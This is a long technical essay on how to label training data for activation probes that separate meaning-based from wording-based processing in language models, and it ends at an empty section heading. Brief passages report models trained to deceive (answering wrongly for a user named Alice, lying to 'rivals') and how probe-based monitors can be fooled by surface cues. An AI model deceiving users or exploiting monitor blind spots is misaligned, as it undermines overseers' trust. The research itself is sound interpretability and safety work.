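# Building ground-truth labels for conceptual versus surface processing when training activation probes

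## What the probe is trained on and what the two labels mean

An activation probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output. Researchers have trained probes on language models to detect parts of speech, sentiment, truth and deception. It is harder to detect whether a model bases its answer on what a text means or on its particular wording. The difference matters in practice because both approaches can produce the same correct answer, but a model that relies on wording may answer wrongly when someone rephrases the question.

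Training such a probe takes examples of conceptual and surface processing, each with a ground-truth label, which training treats as the correct answer. No one can read this label directly from the computation, so whoever builds the dataset has to base it on something observable and hope that it matches the kind of processing that occurred.

### Activations and linear probes

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update as a sum:

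h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the vector after the attention output is added. This running total is the residual stream. From here on, an activation means the residual stream at one layer and one token position. The sum starts with the token's own vector, so traces of the exact wording can persist deep into the network alongside what the model has computed about the content.

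A linear probe gives each coordinate of the activation h a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The number p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the label y is 1, which here stands for conceptual processing. Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts only w and b, so as to minimise the logistic loss over n labelled activations:

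L(w, b) = −(1/n) Σ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

This loss is large when the probe makes a confident wrong prediction and almost zero when it makes a confident right one. Most implementations add a penalty on large weights.

In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of how an activation gets its label. They generated pairs of short passages with the same sentence structure, one expressing ambition and one not, and ran them through Llama-3-8B, an open model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. At each layer they took the activation at the last token (or the average over all tokens) and gave it the label of the passage it came from. Probes on the initial token vectors scored close to 50%, as expected when the input is a single token out of context, and probes on later layers did far better. The procedure labels each activation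 by its passage alone, without inspecting what the model did with that passage.

A simpler method skips the optimisation. It averages the activations in each class and subtracts one average from the other:

d = mean(h | y = 1) − mean(h | y = 0)

The score of a new activation h is its projection d·h. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when the data come in pairs, subtracting one class average from the other cancels whatever the two members of a pair share. It does not cancel a consistent difference between them, such as the positive example always being longer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares this method with logistic regression and notes that logistic regression can find a better boundary where the class averages are a poor guide.

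The two methods can find different directions even when both classify well, so a near-perfect score does not fully determine what a probe has picked up. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) used both methods on a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to separate reasoning problems from factual questions. Each classified almost perfectly, yet the cosine between the two directions (1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular) averaged 0.85 and fell to roughly 0.75 in the middle layers.

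### Conceptual and surface processing

Conceptual processing is computation whose result depends on what the input means. In surface processing, the result depends on particular tokens, their order or a familiar phrasing. Rewording the input without changing its meaning reveals the difference, as does changing the meaning while keeping nearly all the words.

Suppose we give a model the sentence "The dog chased the cat" and ask who was running away. If the model uses the sentence's meaning, its answer should stay the same when we reword the sentence as "The cat had a dog after it", and should change from the cat to the dog when we swap the two nouns. A model that relies on the familiar association of dogs with chasing cats will still answer "the cat" after the swap, and a model that has stored an answer to one exact string may not give that answer when the sentence is reworded.

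*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) applies this pair of tests to school mathematics. Models sometimes gave the right answer without writing any reasoning. They may have computed it silently or recalled it from a leaked benchmark item. If a model recalled the answer, it should still give the old answer after a small edit that alters the problem, and a paraphrase may make it fail. If it computed the answer, the edit should change its answer and the paraphrase should not.

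Each test is weak on its own. A model that relies on one telling word will pass the paraphrase test whenever the paraphrase keeps that word. A model that reacts to every changed token will appear sensitive to meaning even though it isn't.

The definition also concerns the result of the computation, not the activations along the way. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) gives a reason not to label an item by how far its activations move under each change. Edits that changed the meaning shifted the late-layer geometry more than a superficial control did, but rewrites that kept the meaning also shifted it strongly, sometimes more than the meaning-changing edits. Natural rewrites alter words and content in mixed proportions, so the size of the shift does not separate changes in wording from changes in content.

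### Text, task and computation

A training label can describe the text ("this passage is about ambition"), the task the text presents ("this problem calls for reasoning"), or the computation a particular model performs on it. A process probe is meant to detect the computation, so it needs the third kind of label, but an annotator can determine only the first two by reading the text.

Nabi's dataset shows how easily a task label can be mistaken for a label of the computation. Its two classes were 200 mathematics problems and 200 trivia questions, roughly matched for length. Nabi rightly calls "factual recall" an operational task category, since a model may answer a factual question by retrieval, general knowledge or reasoning. A classifier given only the words of the questions reached 96% accuracy, compared with 99.75% for the probe, so vocabulary alone could account for most of the probe's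 success.

One way to tell whether a label describes the passage or the model's computation is to ask whether it would still be correct for a different model. Abdelwahab and colleagues could use the same labelled passages on seven models because a passage expresses ambition whichever model processes it. A label for the computation may not hold for another model, or for the same model after further training, because either could process the item differently.

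A model that has to repeat an English sentence may copy it token by token, or it may carry over the meaning of each word and write that out again. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found separate components for the two routes. The input text, the task and the output are the same either way, so even a careful reader can't tell from the transcript which label applies.

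Work on deception detectors has met a similar problem. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. Its transcripts look like lies, but a conditioned response to the name explains them just as well as an attempt to mislead Alice. Smith et al. argue that telling the two apart requires testing the model in altered scenarios to see what its behaviour depends on, and that for current models the question may even be underdetermined, because it depends on beliefs and goals. The distinction between conceptual and surface processing avoids some of this difficulty, since its definition doesn't refer to beliefs or goals. But counterfactual evidence is still limited, because a model's behaviour on a reworded item is only indirect evidence of how it processed the original.

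### Two labels for something that may not come in two kinds

Labeling every item either conceptual or surface assumes that a model does one or the other. In the copying case, Feucht and colleagues found the two routes working in parallel on ordinary text, which casts doubt on that assumption.

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) provide sharper evidence in *Reason to Rote*. They trained small models from scratch on four-digit addition and corrupted 5% of the training answers so that every digit was wrong. The models learned to reproduce these answers, which they could do only by memorising them. Yet when the researchers decoded the residual stream halfway through a four-layer model, they found the correct first digit on about half of the corrupted items. One layer later, the memorised digit had almost entirely replaced the correct one.

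In a second task, which used two-step questions of the form "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", the researchers erased the intermediate person, the mentor, from the activations. This also damaged recall of the memorised wrong answers, although a plain look-up would not need the mentor. These are tiny models on synthetic data, and larger ones may differ. Still, it is hard to choose a single label for such an item, and the best choice may depend on the layer.

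Other papers divide the categories differently. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) separates three regimes: memorisation, which reproduces a token sequence nearly exactly and tolerates only small changes of form; comprehension, which is robust to changes of form but relies on learned patterns of co-occurrence; and reasoning. Comprehension would survive many paraphrases, so a paraphrase test alone would not distinguish it from reasoning. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) goes further and observes that nearly everything a model does counts as pattern matching if patterns can be at any level of abstraction. It also suggests that human learning has no discrete boundary at which pattern matching becomes abstraction.

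A scale may therefore fit the facts better than a binary label, as might two separate labels, one for each kind of processing, that can both apply. The probe's output can't substitute for these, because p = 0.5 indicates uncertainty between the two labels and isn't evidence that the model did half of each.

### When a surface cue equals the label

Even if the two-way split is sound and every label is correct, the data may not determine what the probe learns. Suppose, as a toy case, that an activation has two coordinates, c and s. c is +1 when the model processes conceptually and −1 when it does not. s is +1 when the text has some surface cue, such as a question mark, and −1 when it does not. If every conceptual item in the training set has the cue and no surface item does, all activations are either (1, 1) or (−1, −1).

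With b = 0, the probe's score w₁c + w₂s comes to w₁ + w₂ on the first kind of item and −(w₁ + w₂) on the second, so the average loss is

L = log(1 + e^(−(w₁ + w₂)))

The loss depends only on the sum of the two weights. It is 0.018 for the weights (4, 0), which track the process, for (0, 4), which track the question mark, and for (2, 2). These three probes differ on a conflict item, a conceptual one with no question mark, whose activation is (1, −1). The first gives it a 98% probability of being conceptual, the second 2%, and the third 50%. More training items of the same two kinds would not distinguish the three probes, and neither would a held-out test set from the same source or a check that the probe fails on random labels.

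In practice, the penalty on large weights breaks the tie, but without regard to meaning. Suppose the cue produces larger differences in the activations, so that s is +3 or −3. The smallest weights that reach a given training score are then in the ratio 1 to 3, and the conflict item (1, −3) gets a score proportional to 1 − 9 = −8, so the probe classifies it as surface. The difference of means points in the same direction and makes the same mistake. The training loss could still fall arbitrarily low even if the model's activations held no trace of the process.

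Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, produced this situation in real models and called it "perfect aliasing". Each prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. The true bit and the prescribed answer are identical on ally trials, so a probe trained on those trials might be tracking either, but they are opposites on rival trials. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 0 means the ranking is perfectly reversed.

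Reward training had taught a Gemma-2-9B model to deceive rivals. The probe fitted on ally trials scored 0.006 for the truth on rival trials, while a probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. The truth was therefore still recoverable, and the first probe's low score did not mean that the model had stopped representing it. The second probe also had about twice as many examples, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from separating the labels.

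Jayabahu also found a more troubling problem with relying on validation accuracy. Two probes for Llama-3.1-8B were both perfect on held-out ally trials but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

Probes appear to perform better when a cue overlaps partially with the label than when it overlaps completely. In the tests of *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), probes identified concepts consistently while the correlation between pairs of concepts in the training data stayed at or below 0.5, and degraded beyond that. But a dataset that takes all its conceptual items from one benchmark and all its surface items from another will have correlations well above 0.5 on many cues at once. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that linear classifiers often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that accompany the concept but are not part of it.

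### Presence and use

Even when a probe detects the right property, its score shows only that the activation contains the information, which the model may not use. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) advise using probes to form hypotheses about which components matter, then intervening on the model to confirm them.

The gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses can be wide. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials where a model had picked the wrong candidate answer, and a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right one with 73.9% accuracy, 37 times the rate of chance. Jayabahu tested use directly by adding the perfect truth probe's direction to the deceptive Gemma model's activations. At the layers and strengths tried, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. Stronger steering of a Qwen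 model produced truthful answers on 57% of the rival trials in which the secret bit was 1, but because the steering was the same on every trial, it may simply have biased the model towards answering 1.

There is no evident reason for a model to record whether it is working from meaning or from wording, so a probe trained on a process label may succeed by detecting something that usually accompanies one kind of processing, such as a topic or a format. Barez and colleagues accept such correlational probes for early detection and triage, where the signal only has to correlate with the behaviour. A monitor built on one would keep working as long as topic and processing went together in the texts it was used on.

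## Labels taken from the benchmark, a judge or an instruction

A researcher can get labels most easily by calling every item of a mathematics benchmark "reasoning" and every item of a trivia benchmark "memory", by asking another language model to score each item, or by telling the model under study to work in a certain way and using that instruction as the label. These are all proxy labels, because they use something observable in place of the computation itself. The distinction between reasoning and memory also differs slightly from the one between conceptual and surface processing, since a model can recall a fact from the meaning of a question regardless of its wording. But the two distinctions are similar enough that studies of one run into the difficulties of the other.

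### Sorting questions into reasoning and memory

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combined the first two methods in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They took MMLU-Pro, a collection of more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, and had GPT-4o score each question from 0 (memory) to 1 (reasoning). Questions that scored above 0.5 went into the reasoning set and the others into the memory set.

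The other benchmarks were added whole. The reasoning set includes GSM8K, which consists of grade-school math word problems, and MGSM, which translates such problems into ten languages. The memory set includes PopQA, which asks for facts about named entities, and the humanities part of C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions.

The researchers ran the questions through a model and took the activation at the last token of each question. At each layer, they subtracted the memory set's mean activation from the reasoning set's to get a direction r.

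They did this for the base and instruction-tuned versions of four models (LLaMA3-8B, Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B). In the middle layers, activations from the reasoning set mostly had a positive component along r, and activations from the memory set mostly had a negative one. Within MMLU-Pro, a question's projection onto r also rose with its GPT-4o score. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they agree completely, was 0.840 for the LLaMA base model and 0.752 for Mistral. Programming problems, which the researchers expected to need both reasoning and memory, fell near the boundary between the two sets.

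They then tested whether the direction affects answers by adding α·r to the activations of every token in the question. They used a positive α on the reasoning datasets and a negative one on the memory datasets, and tuned its size on validation questions. Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 combinations of base model and dataset and stayed the same in the other two. The gains varied a lot. Gemma rose from 29.2% to 44.7% on the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro and LLaMA from 49.0% to 53.1% on GSM8K, while Mistral stayed at 12.0% on MGSM.

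This is decent evidence that the direction influences behaviour, but weaker evidence that the labels are right. The baseline is the unsteered model, and tuning α is effectively a search for a helpful perturbation. Tuning a random direction in the same way would show how much the search alone improves results.

A follow-up has a similar weakness. It used 184 MMLU-Pro questions that LLaMA had answered wrongly and whose projection disagreed with the judge's score. Steering towards the judge's side raised accuracy from 0 to 21%. But accuracy could not fall because every original answer was wrong, and a random new answer to a ten-option question would be right about 10% of the time.

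The experiment closest to conceptual processing used GSM-Symbolic, which takes 100 GSM8K problems as templates and generates 50 versions of each with different numbers. Suppressing the direction lowered accuracy more on these versions than on the original GSM8K, where mild suppression slightly raised it. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models had seen GSM8K in training and answered some of it from memory.

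If that is right, it is evidence against the labels, because the reasoning set includes all of GSM8K. The paper defines memorisation as a failure to generalise to altered versions of a question, but its labelling procedure never tests whether a model can answer altered versions of the question being labelled.

### What the judge was told to reward

GPT-4o scored each question using guidelines in its prompt. A question gains 0.5 if it contains numerical values or percentages, 0.3 for each calculation step and 0.2 for a unit conversion, and loses 0.4 if the answer appears verbatim in science textbooks. The prompt describes the zero end of the scale as factual recall "or the inference of humanities knowledge".

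Under these rules, a question with a number in it and one calculation step scores 0.8, while a question without numbers needs two calculation steps to score above 0.5. In one worked example in the prompt, a neighbour sues the owner of an apartment building. The accompanying analysis describes the question as requiring multi-step reasoning but gives it 0.35 because it is "humanities-oriented", which puts it in the memory set. GPT-4o may not have added up the points strictly, but the guidelines include numbers and subject matter in the label's definition.

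The correlation of 0.840 is less impressive because the score awards points for numerals and arithmetic, so a direction that tracked only those would also correlate with it. The direction r also isn't independent of the scores, because it came from sets of MMLU-Pro questions that were sorted using those same scores.

A better prompt could drop the bonus for numbers, but each question would still get one score for all eight models, because the judge's only input is the question.

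### Whether the direction is lexical

Hong and colleagues argue that r reflects reasoning ability and not superficial word patterns, because the same direction separates every reasoning subset from every memory subset, whether the questions are multiple-choice or open-ended, in physics or chemistry, in English or Chinese. This rules out a cue specific to one language or one answer format. English trivia and Chinese humanities questions, for example, share hardly any words.

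It does not rule out a cue that all the reasoning sets share, and the obvious candidate is numbers. GSM8K and MGSM consist of arithmetic problems, which give quantities and ask for another quantity in any language. A bonus for numbers helped place MMLU-Pro questions in the reasoning set. The memory sets ask about entities and the humanities. Length and question type probably differ too, since a word problem describes a situation before asking "how many", whereas a PopQA item is a single short question.

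Nabi found that a classifier given only the token count could distinguish MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, from PopQA, a set of trivia questions, with about 96.5% accuracy. Pairing each problem with a trivia question of nearly equal length left only 20 examples. Nabi therefore added GSM8K and another trivia set, TriviaQA, and matched the two groups within bins ten tokens wide, which produced the 400-question dataset described earlier. Length-only accuracy fell to 64.75%, so length still partly predicted which group a question came from, and the matching did not address the vocabulary that also distinguishes the two groups.

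The results by layer support the same conclusion. In the earliest layers of Nabi's model, the difference-of-means direction already separated the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.992. A model can hardly have worked on a mathematics problem that early, so the direction there must mostly reflect vocabulary and format. Nabi also considers this plausible.

I don't think Nabi's one argument against a mixture of cues works. Nabi reasons that if length, topic and format each had their own direction, a probe with access to all 1,024 coordinates should beat a projection onto a single direction, and it did not. But a two-class linear probe is itself a projection onto one direction, which can be a weighted sum of any number of cues.

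Nabi used a much smaller model and did not use Hong and colleagues' judge or their exact datasets, so this result does not directly refute theirs. It shows how strong the cues are in this kind of comparison. The problem also occurs outside reasoning. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that probes meant to detect whether a model recognises a test responded overwhelmingly to the structured format of benchmarks.

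*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026) builds on the direction by computing it once from multi-step mathematics and factual-recall tasks, then using it throughout reinforcement learning as a fixed reference for whether a response leans towards reasoning. If the direction mostly tracks arithmetic, the reference does too. The reference may also go out of date during training. Nabi compared a model before and after reinforcement learning and found that the cosine between the old and new directions averaged only 0.453, although each still separated the two groups almost perfectly on its own version of the model.

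### Regressing out the format

An apparent remedy is to measure the format features, remove whatever they predict from the activations, and see whether a probe still works. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, tried this on three supposed modes of reasoning. They took 250 items from each of three benchmarks and labelled each item by its source:

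| Label | Benchmark | Task | Answer options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive | LogiQA 2.0 | apply rules to a passage | 4 |
| Inductive | ARC-Challenge | answer science questions | 4 |
| Abductive | αNLI | pick the hypothesis that best explains two observations | 2 |

The researchers knew that this design mixes mode with source, and chose it because it is standard practice. They ran the 750 items through Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, and trained a logistic probe on the last input token at each layer. At layer 32 the probe classified every held-out item correctly.

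Sahoo and colleagues then fitted a ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) that predicted the activations from the source, the number of answer options and the length of the response. After they subtracted the predictions, a new probe trained on the remainder scored about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They conclude that format accounts for the entire separation.

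One of their supporting figures looks wrong. They report that a classifier given only the number of options reached 33.3% accuracy, which is what it would get by ignoring the number of options. But the 250 abductive items are the only ones with two options, so a classifier can get all of them right. If it then calls every four-option item deductive, it gets another 250 right, or 500 out of 750 (66.7%). If the reported figure is wrong, it understates how well the number of options predicts the label.

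### Why accuracy had to fall to chance

The regression result follows from the design. Source and label are the same variable here, so removing what the source predicts also removes what the label predicts.

Take ordinary least squares first. When the regression knows only an item's source, its best prediction for the activation hᵢ is the average activation of that source, μ. The number of options adds nothing, because the source determines it. What remains is

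rᵢ = hᵢ − μ_source(i)

These residuals average to zero within each source, because least squares makes residuals sum to zero in every group that has its own indicator. Adding response length changes individual residuals but not these averages. Since each source is also a class, every class has the same mean of zero.

Now train a logistic probe on the residuals. With two classes and the logistic loss given earlier, the slope of the loss with respect to the weights is

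∂L/∂w = −(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) rᵢ

At w = 0 the probe gives every item the same probability, and the best choice of b makes that probability equal to π, the share of items with y = 1. The slope becomes

∂L/∂w = −(1/n) [ (1 − π) Σ_{y=1} rᵢ − π Σ_{y=0} rᵢ ] = 0

because both sums are zero. The logistic loss is convex, so a point with zero slope is its minimum, and the best weights are therefore zero. The same argument with three balanced classes gives each class a probability of one third, whatever the item. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from activations, proves the general result: when all classes have the same mean, no linear predictor can beat a constant under any convex loss.

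The derivation holds whether or not the model represents reasoning modes. In the earlier two-coordinate example, c recorded the process and s recorded a surface cue, and the two always agreed. With some noise added, one class averages (1, 1) and the other (−1, −1). Subtracting each class's average leaves only noise around (0, 0), which removes the process signal c along with s, even though c was a perfect signal.

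In practice the result holds only approximately. Ridge regression shrinks its coefficients, so with a penalty of 1 and 250 items per class, about 0.4% of each class mean's distance from the overall mean would remain. Fitting the regression to all the items before cross-validation can also push accuracy below chance, because a class whose residuals average slightly above zero in the training part must then average below zero in the held-out part. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, found below-chance accuracy after such regressions and eliminated the bias by refitting the regression in every fold.

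Snoek and colleagues divide the information about a target into "true signal", which is unrelated to the confound, and "confounded signal", which is related to both the target and the confound. If a balanced two-way label and a balanced two-way cue have correlation ρ, the cue leaves 1 − ρ² of the label's variance unexplained. That is 75% at a correlation of 0.5 and zero at a correlation of 1, as in a dataset with one benchmark per label.

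A more powerful probe doesn't solve the problem. If two classes have equal mean activations, no linear predictor can achieve a lower convex loss than a constant prediction. But *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that nonlinear predictors may still recover the label and that even a linear score can have an informative AUROC. For example, if three positive items score 1, a fourth scores −3 and all negative items score 0, both classes average zero but the AUROC is 0.75.

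The subtraction uses the label and can leave traces of it, so such a leftover would not be evidence of a reasoning mode. The research group EleutherAI analysed this kind of subtraction and found in preliminary experiments that networks trained on the altered data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that regressing out the source may remove genuine signal, and suggest regressing out only option count and response length. That would leave vocabulary and topic untouched. In their own check on the 500 four-option items, where option count cannot help, the probe still distinguished LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly. The probe is therefore certain to fail if the source is regressed out, and almost certain to succeed if only option count and response length are. The study shows that these labels can't separate format from reasoning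 mode, which is a good reason not to trust the original 100%, but it doesn't establish whether the model has distinct modes. Testing that would require a crossed design, with every mode in every format.

The paper's other two tests don't rely on the regression, but they are too weak to be conclusive. In the first, the researchers compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three modes, and the closest description matched the label 42.5% of the time. They treat this as nearly random, but on 750 items it would be about five standard errors above the 33.3% expected by chance. There is some association, though it could come from vocabulary the reasoning shares with the question.

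In the second test, they steered the model from one mode's average towards another's on at most 15 questions it had got wrong. This corrected 40.0% of the answers, compared with 31.7% for random directions of the same size. Five of the 20 random directions evidently did at least as well, which gives p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286. With so few questions, the test could easily have missed a moderate real effect. A direction could also represent a reasoning mode without correcting wrong answers.

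### Labels within one source

Drawing all the classes from the same kind of text avoids the worst of this problem. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) used spans of written reasoning, each labelled with one of eight operations. In all three models tested, probes on the activations outperformed classifiers given only the span's words or only its position. The study also compared spans with similar wording but different operations. The median effect favoured operation over wording for all eight operations, and the confidence interval excluded zero for five.

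This makes a purely lexical explanation less likely than in the benchmark comparisons. But an operation label still describes text, and a model could produce a sentence that looks like a deduction by repeating a familiar phrase.

A researcher can also keep the topic constant by instructing a model to reason about it in different modes. The forum post *Transformers Have Computational Signatures Orthogonal to Semantic Content* describes such an experiment on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. The system prompt specified one of five modes of reasoning for everyday topics, such as how to ride a bike. The experiment tested whether a classifier could identify the instructed mode from statistics of the model's internals, using only topics absent from the classifier's training data. Random guessing would give 20% accuracy.

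The author ran the experiment three times, and compared the classifier with a language-model judge that saw only the output text:

- The first run used modes such as analytical, creative and uncertain. The classifier scored 76% and the judge 60%. The judge always recognised the analytical and creative texts but identified only 7% of the uncertain ones.
- The second used modes such as structured and pedagogical, which changed the layout of the text. The classifier scored 93% and the judge 91%.
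- The third required ordinary paragraphs in every mode. The classifier fell to about 70%, and a classifier based on word frequencies reached 68%.

Overall, the internal features barely beat word counts once the format was the same. The author's argument relies on the results for individual reasoning modes. For Socratic reasoning, which proceeds by questions, the internal classifier scored 65%, word frequencies 45% and the judge 28%. For contrastive reasoning, word frequencies scored 95% and the internal classifier 60%, because the texts contain phrases such as "in contrast". The samples are small, and the judge's 28% is five correct answers out of 18 Socratic texts.

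After the author trained a small neural network to separate the modes, accuracy on new topics was 78% with internal features and 14% with word frequencies. But word frequencies had reached 68% with the earlier classifier, so the drop to 14%, which is below chance, is stronger evidence of overfitting than of a lack of information in the text.

In a prompt-swap control, the system prompt asked for Socratic reasoning, but the user's message overrode it with a request for linear exposition, and the model complied. The classifier could not distinguish these texts from ordinary linear ones, which suggests that it wasn't just detecting the system prompt. However, the output was linear too, so a classifier that detected output style would have given the same result.

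A commenter raised the more basic objection that training a classifier to distinguish two kinds of prompt cannot by itself isolate something independent of meaning. In reply, the author cited the held-out topics, the swap and the poor performance of the text baselines on Socratic reasoning. This evidence answers the objection for topic and the system prompt, but not for output style.

The results are also discouraging for a linear probe on the residual stream. Linear projections of the features did not group the modes, and adding residual-stream features to those from attention and its stored keys and values made the grouping worse.

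A researcher could label examples by instruction, telling a model either to answer from the meaning of a question or to ignore the meaning and go by the wording. But a model told to ignore the meaning can comply in its output while still computing it. The label therefore records what the researcher asked for, which is not necessarily what the model did. Checking it requires evidence of how the model's answers change when the question changes.

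## Labels taken from how the particular model behaves

Two language models may both correctly answer "Sweden" when asked where Astrid Lindgren was born, one because it learned the answer from its training data and the other because the name sounds Swedish. An annotator who sees only the question has to give both models the same label. The alternative is to run each model on several versions of the question and base the label on its answers.

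Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, measured how much models overlap in what they know and in the errors they make. They asked Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B trivia questions, generated six answers per question, and counted a question as known if all six contained the right answer. For each pair of models, the number of questions both knew divided by the number at least one knew was about 0.8 on TriviaQA and 0.6 on Natural Questions, another trivia benchmark. When a changed prompt led models to answer known questions wrongly, those errors overlapped far less, at 0.1 to 0.36.

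Probes for detecting such errors always did better when trained with labels from the model's own answers than with generic labels. But the generic training set paired each question with a ready-made right or wrong answer, so the two sets also differed in who wrote the answers. The comparison favours model-specific data, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the labels.

### How PRISM sorts a model's answers

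The Lindgren example comes from *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024). Their method, PRISM, sorts a model's completions of short prompts into four classes. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B. The prompts covered seven relations, such as place of birth, with at least five templates for each (for example, "X was born in" and "X is originally from").

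The first criterion is whether the model is completing a fact. Its next token must be a valid type of answer, such as a place name after "was born in", rather than "the" or "a".

The second is confidence. The same answer must be among the model's three most likely next tokens for at least five templates. If it appears for only one template, PRISM treats it as a guess, and it drops the cases in between.

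The third is whether the answer could come from a cue in the wording. Saynova and colleagues use three filters:

- The overlap filter flags an answer that repeats part of the subject, as when a model continues "San Salcos, the capital of" with "Sal".
- The name filter prompts the model with "[X] is a common name in the following country:" (or city) and flags the original answer if it is among the ten likeliest tokens.
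- The prompt filter replaces the subject with a generic one, such as "He" or "It", and makes the same check.

A flag shows that a cue might be enough to produce the answer, but the model may also have learned the fact. PRISM therefore also uses the subject's Wikipedia page views in 2019 to estimate whether the model has learned it, because models are more likely to have learned facts about popular subjects. Recall items need more than 1,000 views. For the heuristic class, PRISM uses a name generator to invent people, towns and companies that no model could have learned about.

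The table gives the number of prompts in each class, with the number of distinct facts in brackets.

| Class | How PRISM selects it | GPT-2 XL | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | Wikipedia sentences that do not call for a fact | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Guesswork | real, little-known subject; answer appears for one template | 3,282 (3,181) | 2,917 (2,846) | 2,822 (2,220) |
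| Heuristics recall | invented subject; confident answer with one type of cue | 8,352 (1,868) | 8,414 (1,960) | 9,224 (2,062) |
| Exact fact recall | real, popular subject; confident, correct answer with no cue | 1,322 (191) | 5,481 (580) | 5,995 (601) |

The 1,322 prompts in GPT-2 XL's recall class come from only 191 facts, with about seven wordings of each, so the class has far fewer independent examples than prompts.

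### Correct answers that may not be recall

Earlier studies of how models retrieve facts relied heavily on CounterFact, a collection of factual prompts, especially on 1,209 that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Saynova and colleagues' filters flagged 510 of these as likely to rest on heuristics: 335 for the prompt, 155 for the name and 20 for both. Of the 1,209 items, 365 had subjects with low page views. Only 478, about 40%, had a popular subject and no flag.

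The 510 is a good reason to be cautious about using correct answers as evidence of recall, but it is not a count of answers the model actually got from cues. The filters flagged 41% of items with popular subjects and 47% of items with unpopular ones. If the flags closely matched what the model relied on, the difference should be larger, because the model presumably knows much more about popular subjects.

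The evidence for the prompt filter is better. The researchers added noise to the subject's token vectors and measured how far the probability of the original answer fell. The probability fell less on items with a prompt flag (Spearman correlation of −0.41), which makes sense if the answer on those items depends little on the subject. The noise made the answer more likely on 22 items, 18 of which had a prompt flag.

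After adding the noise, causal tracing restores one internal state at a time to its original value and measures how much of the lost probability returns. Earlier researchers had found that the middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token mattered most, and took this to be where models look up facts.

Saynova and colleagues found that pattern clearly only in the exact-recall class. In guesswork and generic language modelling, late layers at the last token of the prompt mattered most. In heuristics recall, no position stood out. When they mixed the three factual classes in roughly equal parts, the recall pattern reappeared, even though about two thirds of the items came from classes that did not show it on their own. Researchers studying such a mixture could easily conclude that the model looks up every answer in the same way.

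The researchers also trained a small neural network to predict the class from the tracing results. It was right 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The four classes therefore differ inside the model, but the kind of processing is not the only difference between them.

### Famous names and invented names

Every heuristic item in PRISM has an invented subject, and every recall item has a well-known one. A probe trained on these two classes could succeed by detecting whether the model has seen the name before. The question mark in the earlier two-coordinate example caused the same problem, as a surface cue that always matched the label. The invented subjects also weaken the tracing result, since the model has nothing to look up about an invented person.

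*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that Gemma 2 models carry a signal of whether they know an entity. The study used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into many features, few of them active at once. One feature was active almost only on entities the model could recall facts about, such as "Michael Jordan", and another almost only on entities it could not, such as the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same features worked for basketball players, films, cities and songs, and Llama 3.1 8B had similar ones.

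Saynova and colleagues used different models, but if those models have a familiarity signal, a probe could score highly by detecting that signal alone. Such a probe would classify a guess about a celebrity as recall.

Drawing both classes from the same subjects would remove this cue. For example, a model might recall where a famous writer was born but guess the place of death from the writer's name. The name would be equally familiar in both classes, but the relation (place of birth or place of death) would also have to vary independently of the label. Correctness and confidence also need attention. PRISM's recall items are all correct, while a question about an invented person has no correct answer. Recall answers tend to have higher probabilities, and the tracing results changed when Saynova and colleagues looked at low-probability answers.

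### Whether recalling a fact is conceptual

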